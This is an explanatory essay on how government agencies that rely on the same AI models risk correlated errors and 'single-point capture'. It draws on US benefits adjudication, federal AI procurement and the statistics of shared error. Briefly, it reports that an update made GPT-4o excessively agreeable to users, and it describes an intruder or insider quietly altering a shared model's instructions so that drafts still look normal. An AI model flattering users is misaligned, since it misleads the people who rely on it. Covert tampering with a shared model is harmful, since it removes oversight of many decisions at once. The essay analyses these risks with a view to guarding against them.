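# Correlated failure and single-point capture in administrations run on one AI model

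## Officials, AI models and the parts that agencies share

A correlated failure happens when many parts of a system go wrong together because they depend on something in common. Engineers have long worried about such failures in aircraft and power stations. Public administration now faces the same risk, because agencies use large language models (AI systems trained on text, which produce text in reply) to summarise files, check payments and draft decisions. Copies of one model judge a case much more alike than different officials would, so they are more likely to make the same mistake.

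If an administration runs on copies of one model, the copies may all make the same mistake, and whoever controls the model may control every office at once. No known national administration runs on a single model, so the argument rests largely on evidence from older systems and on reasoning about how models work.

### One claim in two offices

A warehouse worker in the United States who hurts her back can apply for disability benefits from the Social Security Administration (SSA), a federal agency. A local SSA field office takes her application and verifies that she meets the non-medical requirements, such as those on age and employment. According to SSA's *Disability Determination Process*, the field office then sends the file to a state agency, where staff ask her own doctors for evidence and arrange a further examination if that evidence is insufficient. Usually a medical or psychological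 consultant and a lay specialist then judge whether she is disabled under the law. If they find that she is, the field office calculates her benefit and starts paying it.

Other people check the states' disability decisions. SSA's *Determinations of Disability*, a handbook text last revised in 2011, describes federal reviewers who examine a continuing sample of these decisions and can reverse them. A worker who loses can, in most states, ask for a reconsideration by someone who had no part in the first decision. After that, she can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to an Appeals Council.

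No rule settles exactly how much pain stops a person from working. Officials have *discretion*, the room that law and practice leave them to judge such cases, and they use it differently. Some of the difference is *noise*, which is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases, by different officials or by one official at different times. *Bias* is the average error in one direction, which remains when the noise is averaged out. If the correct payment is $1,000 a month and three officials award $900, $1,000 and $1,100, their awards are noisy but unbiased. If all three award $900, their awards are biased but have no noise.

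A disability examiner who underrates back pain harms the claimants in her own caseload. Her colleague may err the other way, and a third person with his own habits handles any reconsideration. Anyone who wanted the whole programme to underrate back pain would need many people to cooperate.

The worker's claim could instead go to an office like the one Nevada designed for unemployment appeals. Under the old process, a referee, the state employee who hears the appeal, took evidence and wrote a decision within 30 days. In the new process, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), software compares the hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision. A referee must still sign it. Officials told The Nevada Independent, for *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*,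 that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, and that human review would add ten to thirty minutes. On the simplest appeals, the tool would therefore save no time if the referee checked its ruling properly.

Nevada's contract with Google required the tool to reach decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to draw on all the documents. The agency's director said his staff had since fixed these faults. A referee who misremembers a law gets it wrong only in his own hearings, but a tool that picks the wrong law for a type of case can repeat the error in the draft for every such case, whichever referee receives it.

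The agency wanted that sort of uniformity. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry written before the rollout, lists more consistent application of the law among the tool's benefits. That consistency helps when the tool interprets the law correctly.

Suppose the model misreads a rule about back injuries. The draft refusing a worker's claim will contain the error, and if the official who reconsiders her case uses the same model, the second draft probably will too. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) makes the general point that AI checkers copied from one model share blind spots, so they may agree only because they are all wrong in the same way. A court may not help much either. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) notes that in Nevada's unemployment cases, a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

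Agencies also use AI outside appeals. Utah uses an assistant built on Google's Gemini to question unemployment claimants and organise the facts for adjudicators, according to a press release from the contractor, Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026). Kansas has automated some adjudication and leaves the cases that need judgment to staff, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks benefit claims for review, but says staff will always make the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Michigan checks food-assistance payments with an AI tool before issuing them. In Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing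 SNAP payments* (2026), a state official said the tool had made 17,500 checks in three months, far more than he thought a person or a team could do in a year.

### The layers of a deployed model

The "model" an office uses consists of several parts controlled by different people. The most basic are the *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. They are identical in every copy. Agencies generally get them from a *vendor*, the company that supplies a model or the software agencies use to reach it. For example, TechRadar's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* reported that the state would use Google's Vertex AI Studio and train no model of its own. The weights change when someone trains the model further or replaces it with a new version, but not simply from deciding cases.

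Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, such as past disability decisions. It produces a variant of the weights that only the users of that variant share. Vendors also fine-tune their models before release, and every customer receives those changes.

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request or a case file. They might cover how to treat missing evidence, or when to pass a file to a person. Several parties can write instructions, so vendors rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers (those who build services on the model) can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should obey developers and users unless an instruction falls into specific categories that require refusal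 or a safer answer. The vendor writes the top level of the ranking, and Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever controls that level can change the other rules. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

Reference documents are the statutes, manuals and earlier rulings that software looks up and supplies with the case file. When Nevada's tool cited the wrong law, the error could have come from these documents, the prompt or the model's weights, and each would have needed a different fix. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* had warned that AI might make it hard to pinpoint where and why an error arose.

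Officials reach all this through a platform, such as USAi, which the General Services Administration (GSA) launched in August 2025. GSA supplies US federal agencies with technology and other services. USAi offers models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others through a single interface, so agencies can share the platform without sharing a model. Agencies decide who uses which models and configure settings (FedTech, 2025). But the GSA team built system prompts and guardrails into the platform itself, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, and set up a dedicated environment for each partner agency. GSA's own staff use USAi for office work such as drafting and summarising. This is very different from deciding benefit claims, but the privacy assessment that GSA (2026) published for that use states that nobody independently verifies the generated answers unless the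 business process using them includes that check.

Agencies receive new model versions through an update channel. In Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud service for US public bodies, customers with standard deployments can have them upgrade automatically when a new default version appears or when the current version expires, or they can opt out of automatic upgrades. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. An agency that opts out can keep its current version only until Microsoft retires it, after which the deployment stops working.

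| Layer | Who can change it | How many agencies a change reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor that trains the model | Every agency that runs that version |
| Fine-tuning | The vendor, or an agency or contractor where the vendor allows it | Every agency that uses the tuned variant, which may be only one |
| System prompt | Vendor, platform operator and agency, each at its own level | All customers, all agencies on the platform, or one agency |
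| Reference documents | Usually the agency or its contractor | Every agency that draws on the same collection |
| Platform | Its operator | Potentially every agency on it, whichever model each has chosen |
| Update channel | The vendor or cloud provider sets retirement dates; the agency chooses among upgrade policies | Every agency on the retiring version, though not all on the same day |

*Configuration* means everything that people can change around the weights: the system prompt, settings, filters, reference documents and choice of model version. A model's answer depends on both the weights and all the text it is given, so two agencies with the same weights may be only partly alike. For example, one state might use its prompt to instruct the model to request a missing doctor's report, while another instructs it to recommend refusal. The warehouse worker would then get different drafts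 in the two states if her report was missing, but probably the same draft if her file was complete. If the weights lead the model to underrate pain that a claimant describes in clumsy English, both states have that fault, unless one of them has noticed it and written an instruction to correct it.

Some experiments support this picture, though none come from benefit offices. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) used standard fairness datasets to test whether shared components lead to the same people getting bad outcomes everywhere. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a base model gave mixed results that depended a good deal on how the experimenters had adapted it to each task. The mixed results are a reason to be careful with real cases like Nevada and Utah. Both states bought Google technology for unemployment claims, but one tool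 drafts appeal rulings and the other gathers facts, and public accounts do not establish that the two run on the same weights.

### Shared errors and the three routes to them

A *shared error* is a mistake that many decision-makers make because they rely on the same component. Engineers call it a common-cause or common-mode failure. The component can be any layer in the table or a misprinted paper manual. *Correlated errors* are errors that coincide more often than they would if each decision-maker erred independently. An auditor can find correlation by comparing decisions, but has to trace the cause before calling it a shared error.

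*Monoculture*, a term borrowed from farming, means that many decision-makers use the same model or models that behave alike. Buying from two vendors may not prevent it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a theoretical model of two firms hiring through one algorithm to show that monoculture can, but does not always, lower the average quality of decisions even when nothing breaks.

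The worst result for an applicant is *systemic exclusion*, rejection by every decision-maker she turns to. The warehouse worker may apply for food assistance and housing help as well as disability benefits. If the same fault causes all three refusals, applying elsewhere will not help her.

A shared failure can begin in three ways, the first of which is by accident. Training may leave a blind spot, a contractor may load an outdated manual, or an update may introduce a fault. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable to its users. OpenAI attributed this to a change in the reward signals used in training and admitted that it had no specific test for the fault before release. A benefits office using that version would have ended up with an over-agreeable assistant without changing anything itself.

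The second route is through the vendor, which can have an outage or be compromised. An outage stops the drafts, so everyone notices, and unpaid claimants queue up. If an intruder alters the model or its instructions, the drafts may still arrive on time and look normal.

In the third route, someone with authority over a shared layer, who might work for the vendor, the platform operator or the government itself, changes it on purpose. The change may be lawful, as when a new government with a mandate for stricter rules has its staff rewrite the prompt. But an unlawful order can be carried out the same way. In the human office, such an order has to pass through examiners and supervisors, who can ask for it in writing, delay or refuse. In the model office, one person with the right access may be able to carry it out with a single edit. *Single-point capture* means gaining control over many agencies'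 decisions by controlling one component that they share. An intruder can do this as well as an insider, so it can happen by the second route or the third.

### Between one model and full independence

An administration that runs entirely on one model is an extreme case, useful because it shows the mechanism where it is strongest. Full independence is the opposite extreme. SSA's examiners are not fully independent, because they work under one statute and federal reviewers check their decisions partly to make them consistent with national policy. Real administrations fall between these extremes, and their position depends on how many models they use, how much configuration they share, how many decisions pass through a model, and how closely anyone checks the results.

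US federal agencies disagree about keeping a person involved in AI tasks. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an Agriculture Department IT manager told a conference in October 2026 that his department no longer had the staff to do so, while an adviser at Customs and Border Protection spoke in favour of it. *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) covers the Department of Veterans Affairs, where officials have said that AI will not replace their human claims processors. A member of Congress responded that some employees report incorrect information from the claims technology they already have.

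Agencies also differ in their choice of models. USAi lets its users pick from several. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, uses only specific ones. Its head of IT management told the same conference that the agency deliberately limited the choice so that staff could trust what the models produce. This caution narrows the range of models within an agency, and across government too if other careful agencies choose the same few.

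## How agencies come to depend on the same few models

The National Nuclear Security Administration deliberately chose its short list of models, but other US agencies tend to end up with a similar list without planning to. This happens because few companies make leading models, and the government has made their products much easier to buy than other companies' products.

### Few sellers and one buyer

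Training a leading model is very expensive, but the training cost stays the same however many customers use the model. A company with many customers can spread that cost across all of them, so a newcomer struggles to match its price. Bain, a consulting firm, estimated in 2025 that AI companies would need $2 trillion a year in revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing they were building, about twice the world market for business software. Garland (2026), in *The coming AI reckoning*, cites this estimate and expects that some AI investments will fail and that prices will rise faster as the industry consolidates.

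GSA made most of the leading models available to agencies within two months. In August 2025 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to the schedule agencies buy from. Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, followed in September, and GSA (2025) described it as the last "frontier" model to join its suite. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, so GSA evidently thought that only a handful of companies made them.

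Agencies buy these models through OneGov, a purchasing programme that GSA started in April 2025. GSA negotiates a price and standard terms with each vendor, and any agency can order on those terms. Agencies used to negotiate separately and often paid different prices for the same software. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, the chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare asked whether anyone would rather have 50 agencies negotiate for similar services than have one negotiate for the whole government. GSA estimates that agencies can save 70% to 90% on tools they already use.

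OneGov affects which models an agency can get quickly, although it does not tell the agency which one to use. Brian Peltier, SSA's deputy chief information officer, told a conference that officials would have to consider "not just what do we want" but what they could pull in faster from the marketplace. An official who thinks this way might pass over a better tool for disability claims because GSA has no agreement for it. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, objected that one general contract could not describe what each agency needs from the same product. GSA replied that agencies still make their own decisions about data and deployment.

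### The near-free year

OneGov's first AI offers cost almost nothing. GSA (2025) announced the ChatGPT offer in August 2025, and rival companies soon made similar ones.

| Model | First OneGov offer | Terms by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage charges for 27 months from October 1, 2026 |
| Claude | $1, eventually running to October 31, 2026 | 40% off usage charges, with no minimum purchase |
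| Gemini | $0.47 per agency for a year | The same price until February 28, 2027 |

Grok cost $0.42, so an agency could buy all four for under $3. Prices this low gave agencies little reason to choose one big vendor over another, but they favoured companies rich enough to give their product away over smaller ones that needed the revenue.

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to a GSA official in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Garland points out that this is somewhat more than the estimated size of the federal workforce. The figure counts everyone with access, and many of them may never have used the tools.

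The same official said in August that prices would "eventually increase", and prices for two of the three models soon did. GSA announced OpenAI's new terms in September, and MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* covers Anthropic's. Google kept its old price, as Will reported in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic now charge agencies by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes, so the bill grows with use. Analysts warn that such bills are hard to predict, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, expects AI use to slow over the next eight to ten months as the cheap offers end, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to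 Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

Charging by use could lead agencies to use more vendors or fewer. With no minimum purchase, an agency can split its work between two vendors without paying for everything twice. But it still has to get the second product through security approval, train staff on it and connect it to agency files, so an agency with a tight budget may decide that one vendor is enough.

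### Security approval and shared platforms

A federal agency needs an "authority to operate" before it can run a new system, and getting one can take months. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to its approved tools only "after months of security testing" (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Much of this work carries over from one agency to the next, so a vendor that has done it once has a head start at other agencies.

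GSA's USAi platform spares agencies most of this work. It offers models from Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google, according to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*. USAi was free at first, but since September 2026 agencies have paid a platform fee plus usage costs, as Will reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026).

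Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, argued in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) that USAi is worth paying for. He said that agencies left to themselves run isolated trials and keep "solving the same problems over and over" in different ways. GSA does the "boring" work of buying and testing once, so that each agency can "turn the key" and start. He contrasted this with the government's move to cloud computing, which went agency by agency and took decades.

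Palmer's argument is strongest for small agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees reported about five AI uses each in 2025, compared with 211 for the average large agency. A small agency is unlikely to have people who can examine a model properly, and a central team that finds a flaw can fix it for everyone.

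If the central team misses a flaw, however, every agency that relies on its review gets that flaw. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that the small federal office responsible for checking cloud security was an early target of the Trump administration's cost-cutters, and that cloud companies pay the supposedly independent assessors who examine them. Even a careful security review mainly checks whether outsiders can reach the data or break into the system. It does not establish whether the model underrates back pain, so an agency that buys an approved model still has to test that itself.

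### Nine months of Gemini at the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, offered its staff only one AI model on its GenAI.mil platform for most of a year. It launched the platform for unclassified work in December 2025 and made it available on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors, according to Joint Base San Antonio. The model was a version of Google's Gemini. The department called Gemini "the first of several" in its launch announcement, but it did not add Grok and ChatGPT until August 31, 2026.

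In the meantime, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", as quoted in The Ritz Herald's *War Department Adds ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil Platform*. By the time the other models arrived, more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million personnel had used the platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. A senior official later claimed more than two million users in a single week, Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

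This is probably the closest any large US government body has come to putting its whole workforce on one model, but it was still far from an administration run by one. The department promotes these tools for jobs such as planning, logistics and paperwork, and it also had sources of AI other than GenAI.mil. Press reports cited by Brookings say the department used Claude through a contract with the software company Palantir.

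The department has since widened its choice of models. It said that adding Grok would help it avoid dependence on one vendor, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* tells staff that they can now get "a first, second and third opinion". How independent those opinions are depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Why an agency might stay with its first vendor

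Staff who have spent months with one assistant may not want another. Garland calls this "emotional incumbency" and predicts that it will become an important hidden cause of dependence on vendors. Chatbots do tend to flatter their users, which could encourage attachment, but he offers no measurements of how attached officials have become.

His technical argument is easier to check. An agency can move its documents and chat records to a new vendor fairly easily, but it can't move a model it has fine-tuned on one company's platform, and it would have to rebuild the search indexes and automated assistants it set up there. Leaving therefore means a greater loss for an agency that has invested more in making a model good at its own work.

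One partial remedy is an application programming interface (API), which lets an agency's own software send requests directly to a model. With APIs from several vendors, an agency can build one system and choose which model answers each request. Garland says the cheap OneGov offers generally left this access out. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, complained to GAO that the vendors had designed the offers to trap agencies. GAO dismissed his protests in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether he was right. The newer deals partly address his complaint, since the discount described in Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) covers its API.

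Garland's example of what may lie ahead is the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had relied on Microsoft for decades when it signed a contract in April 2025 to pay the company $930 million a year for software. Agencies do not yet depend on AI vendors to that degree. According to Anthropic's own figures, usage of Claude in federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year, even though the Trump administration tried to ban the company's models during that time. Every vendor's usage may have grown, but agencies were clearly still willing to take on a supplier.

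### What agencies use AI for

An agency can buy a chatbot for everyone without using it to decide anyone's benefits. The best evidence on what agencies do with AI is the inventory of uses they compile for the White House budget office. In 2025, according to Brookings, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than a year earlier. Five large agencies accounted for over half.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion article, reports a total of 3,611 of these uses in April 2026, with 1,818 deployed or in trials. Agencies classed 445 as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences for someone. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, the Justice Department 114 and Homeland Security 55, so three departments accounted for 86% of the high-impact uses.

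The true number of uses that affect people may be higher. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer counted as high-impact in 2025. One helps FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. By that test, a tool that drafts a refusal for an official to sign might not count either. SSA listed 17 uses that support services and benefits processing, about half of its total.

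Agencies are also supposed to report how they test and monitor high-impact systems and how people can appeal. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in operation.

The inventory does not show how many decisions depend on the same model. Many of the systems listed are not language models, and most entries give no details about the tool's development. Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed uses that do include those details. Two contractors could use the same model to build tools for two agencies without either agency realising it.

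The federal government is far from running on one model, and even a single department may use several. Health and Human Services already uses Google's Gemini agents for government work, according to FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*. In October 2026 the department announced that it intended to buy Claude without a competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). Purchasing is much more concentrated. GSA negotiates the prices, runs the shared platform and is drafting a standard AI clause for contracts. Microsoft, Nvidia and others have objected to the clause, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). For now, a bad decision at GSA could probably affect more agencies than a flaw in any one model.

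### Governments that plan a more unified system

Some governments want to go further. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi announced a plan to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on becoming the world's first fully "AI-native" government by 2027. Its targets are to automate all government processes, move all government computing to a cloud it controls, and put back-office work on a single software platform. The plan also calls for more than 200 AI tools, which could run on many models or on very few. Abu Dhabi already has an app, TAMM, that combines services from many public bodies, giving residents a single entry point whether or not it runs on one model.

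Albania's announcement was more ambitious but had less substance. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet and said it would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella, which the government's digital agency built with Microsoft, had until then helped people find services and obtain documents on the state's online portal. The decree that established the new role made Rama personally responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. If Diella did decide every tender, one fault could shut a company out of all of them.

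## The arithmetic of shared error

A government could replace a thousand officials with one model and expect as many mistakes as before. But the actual number could differ from that expectation by much more, and the mistakes could fall repeatedly on the same people.

### Which errors cancel out

Take again the three officials who award $900, $1,000 and $1,100 when the correct payment is $1,000. Statisticians often score such awards by their *mean squared error*: they square each error and average the squares. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of $100 counts as much as four errors of $50. The score has two parts:

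mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation, or how far awards typically lie from their own average. The three officials have no bias and about $82 of noise, so they score about 6,700. A model that always awards $900 scores 10,000, all of it from bias. If it always awarded $950, it would score 2,500 and be more accurate than the officials by this measure.

Over a million such claims, the officials' overpayments and underpayments cancel out, so the government spends about the right amount. But the model that pays $950 on every $1,000 claim underpays claimants by $50 million in total each month.

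Errors that officials share don't cancel out either. Suppose the errors of n officials each have standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two officials have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the officials' average error is then:

variance of the average = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

When ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/n, which approaches zero as the office grows. When ρ is 1, it stays at σ², so a thousand officials are no steadier than one. For values in between, it falls towards ρσ² as the office grows, but never below it. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups solve problems, expresses this limit as an effective number of voters. However large a group is, its vote is no steadier than that of 1/ρ independent people, which is ten people when ρ is 0.1.

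### A thousand officials or one model

If 1,000 officials decide 1,000 cases each, and their error rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the government should expect 50,000 errors in the million cases. If it then replaces the officials with one model whose error rate comes from the same distribution, as if it had picked an official at random and copied him a thousand times, it should still expect 50,000 errors.

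The number of errors an official makes in 1,000 cases varies with luck and skill. Luck contributes about 47 to the variance. Skill contributes 900, because a standard deviation of 3 percentage points is 30 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 squared is 900. For 1,000 independent officials, the variances add up to about 947,000, which gives a standard deviation of about 970 errors across the million cases. A single model applies the same skill to all million cases, so the same 3 percentage points give a standard deviation of 30,000 errors.

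| Who decides the million cases | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent officials | 50,000 | about 970 |
| 1,000 officials whose error rates have a correlation of 0.1 | 50,000 | about 9,500 |
| One model | 50,000 | about 30,000 |

The independent officials will almost always make between 47,000 and 53,000 errors. The model's possible totals depend on how error rates are distributed. Suppose that nine in ten officials, or models, err in 4% of cases and the tenth errs in 14%, which gives the same average and standard deviation as before. About a hundred of the officials are bad at the job, but the other nine hundred keep the total near 50,000. The model has a 90% chance of making about 40,000 errors and a 10% chance of making about 140,000. Most governments that switched to a model would therefore see fewer errors and be pleased with the change.

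Replacing the model makes a disaster more likely over time. If the government got a new version every year, each with a 10% chance of being bad, it would have a 65% chance of getting at least one bad version in ten years. The 65% figure assumes the versions are unrelated, which is unlikely if they come from the same vendor.

The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, for two reasons. First, real officials are not fully independent, and even a correlation of 0.1 between their error rates would raise the standard deviation tenfold, to about a third of the model's. Second, the government can test a model before using it. On 1,000 old cases with known answers, a good version would make about 40 errors and a bad one about 140, so the government could easily tell them apart. The test would not reveal a fault that affects only new kinds of case.

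### Three reviewers and a common cause

Suppose three reviewers each err in 10% of cases and decide by majority. If they err independently, exactly two of them are wrong in 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong in 2.8%. If the three are perfect copies, they err on the same cases, so the majority is wrong in 10%, as often as a single reviewer.

Reliability engineers have a simple model for situations in between, the *beta-factor model*. Rausand and Lundteigen credit it to K. N. Fleming in 1975 in their teaching slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Beta is the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause, and the model assumes that a common cause makes every component fail together.

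If beta is 60%, a common cause makes all three reviewers wrong in 6% of cases. In the other 94%, each reviewer errs separately 4% of the time, and at least two err in just under 0.5% of those cases. The panel is wrong in about 6.4% of all cases. (This is slightly rough, since it assumes each reviewer has an error rate of 9.8% rather than 10%.) The panel cuts the error rate by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for three independent reviewers, so the common cause removes half the benefit.

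A beta of 60% would be extraordinarily high for machinery. A checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their signals, such as valves. With a beta of 10%, the panel would be wrong in about 3.3% of cases, only slightly more often than a panel of independent reviewers.

AI reviewers seem to be much more alike than that. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured an average correlation of about 0.6 between models from different families, although their measure does not convert directly into a beta. They also give a formula for the error that remains however many equally good reviewers vote:

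remaining error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

Here p is each reviewer's chance of being right, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the area under a bell curve up to a chosen point. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, even an infinite panel is wrong in about 5% of cases.

When Li and Hai ran the same model several times on the same question, the runs were nearly identical, and a majority vote of three was barely better than a single run. An agency may do better by presenting the case differently in each run. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that identify speakers at council meetings. All three were built on one model, but each received the material in a different form. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote was more accurate than any of the three.

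### Cases that are hard for everyone

Reviewers can fail together even when they share no component. Two officials who have never met may both misjudge a back injury because the medical records contradict each other.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics of this for NASA. Engineers who wanted very reliable software for aircraft would have several teams write the same program separately, then let the programs vote. They hoped that teams working apart would make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee considered the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on each possible input, which is a measure of how hard that input is. For two programs chosen at random, they showed that:

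chance that both fail = (average error rate)² + variance of the error rate across cases

Even programs with low error rates fail independently only if the variance in difficulty is zero, meaning every case is equally hard.

Suppose officials err in 1% of easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and in 41% of hard ones, which make up the other 10%. Their average error rate is 5%. If their errors were independent, two officials would both be wrong in 0.25% of cases. Because both err more on the hard cases, they are both wrong in 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%. The second official therefore repeats about a third of the first one's mistakes, rather than the twentieth expected if their errors were independent.

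This changes what a shared model should be compared with. If the agency replaces the second official with a copy of the first, the two will both be wrong in 5% of cases. That is three times the rate for two separate people, though it would be twenty times if people's errors were independent. Difficulty also complicates measurement, because two models may agree on wrong answers only because the questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that allowing for difficulty removed much of the correlation that earlier work had reported. They warn that the correction can go too far, because if all the models in a study are alike, the questions they get wrong through a shared weakness will look hard.

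Extra reviewers help less than expected with hard cases, and sometimes make errors more likely. In the example above, a majority of three officials would be wrong in 3.7% of cases, instead of the 0.7% that independence predicts. If some kind of case misleads 60% of officials, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a larger panel does worse still. In Eckhardt and Lee's illustration, which used an invented but plausible spread of difficulty, engineers who assumed independence would have built five versions of the program to get the chance of failure below one in a billion, when they needed seventeen.

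### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for using many judges is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) explain in *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, greater than one half and independent of whether the others are right. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

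Independence is a stronger assumption than it sounds. Jurors who vote in secret and never confer have still heard the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may fool them all. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the jurors' votes to have no common cause more recent than the defendant's actual guilt or innocence. Shared evidence is such a cause, and it is present in most trials and expert panels.

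Looking only at cases with the same evidence may well make jurors' errors independent, but Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that it breaks the theorem's other assumption, that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. When the evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong, and adding jurors raises the chance of a wrong verdict.

*Odds Law* shows that the error rate of a very large group's majority approaches the share of cases in which something common to all the members pushes their chance of being right below 50%. In the example with hard cases, officials get 41% of those cases wrong, so a majority vote of a large enough panel would decide nearly all of them correctly. If officials got 60% of them wrong, a single official would err in 6.9% of all cases and a very large panel in 10%.

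Something similar may have happened when *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models. The majority vote was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones presumably lowered the majority's score too.

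Agencies seldom vote on a benefit claim, but a claimant who asks for reconsideration relies on the same principle as Condorcet's jury.

### Why competing employers may lose by sharing an algorithm

In the examples so far, sharing a judge changes the spread of errors but not the average quality of decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, under which sharing can lower the average too, rests on these premises:

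1. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The candidates differ in value, but the firms cannot observe their true values.
2. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm from a single vendor. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.
3. A more accurate ranking has a better candidate at the top, on average, even after some candidates have left the pool.
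4. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list, and the candidate accepts.
5. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is worth more, on average, than the next one on that list.
6. The firm that hires last does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

Under these premises, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what its rival does. Yet the two firms would hire better people if both used humans. The result resembles Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

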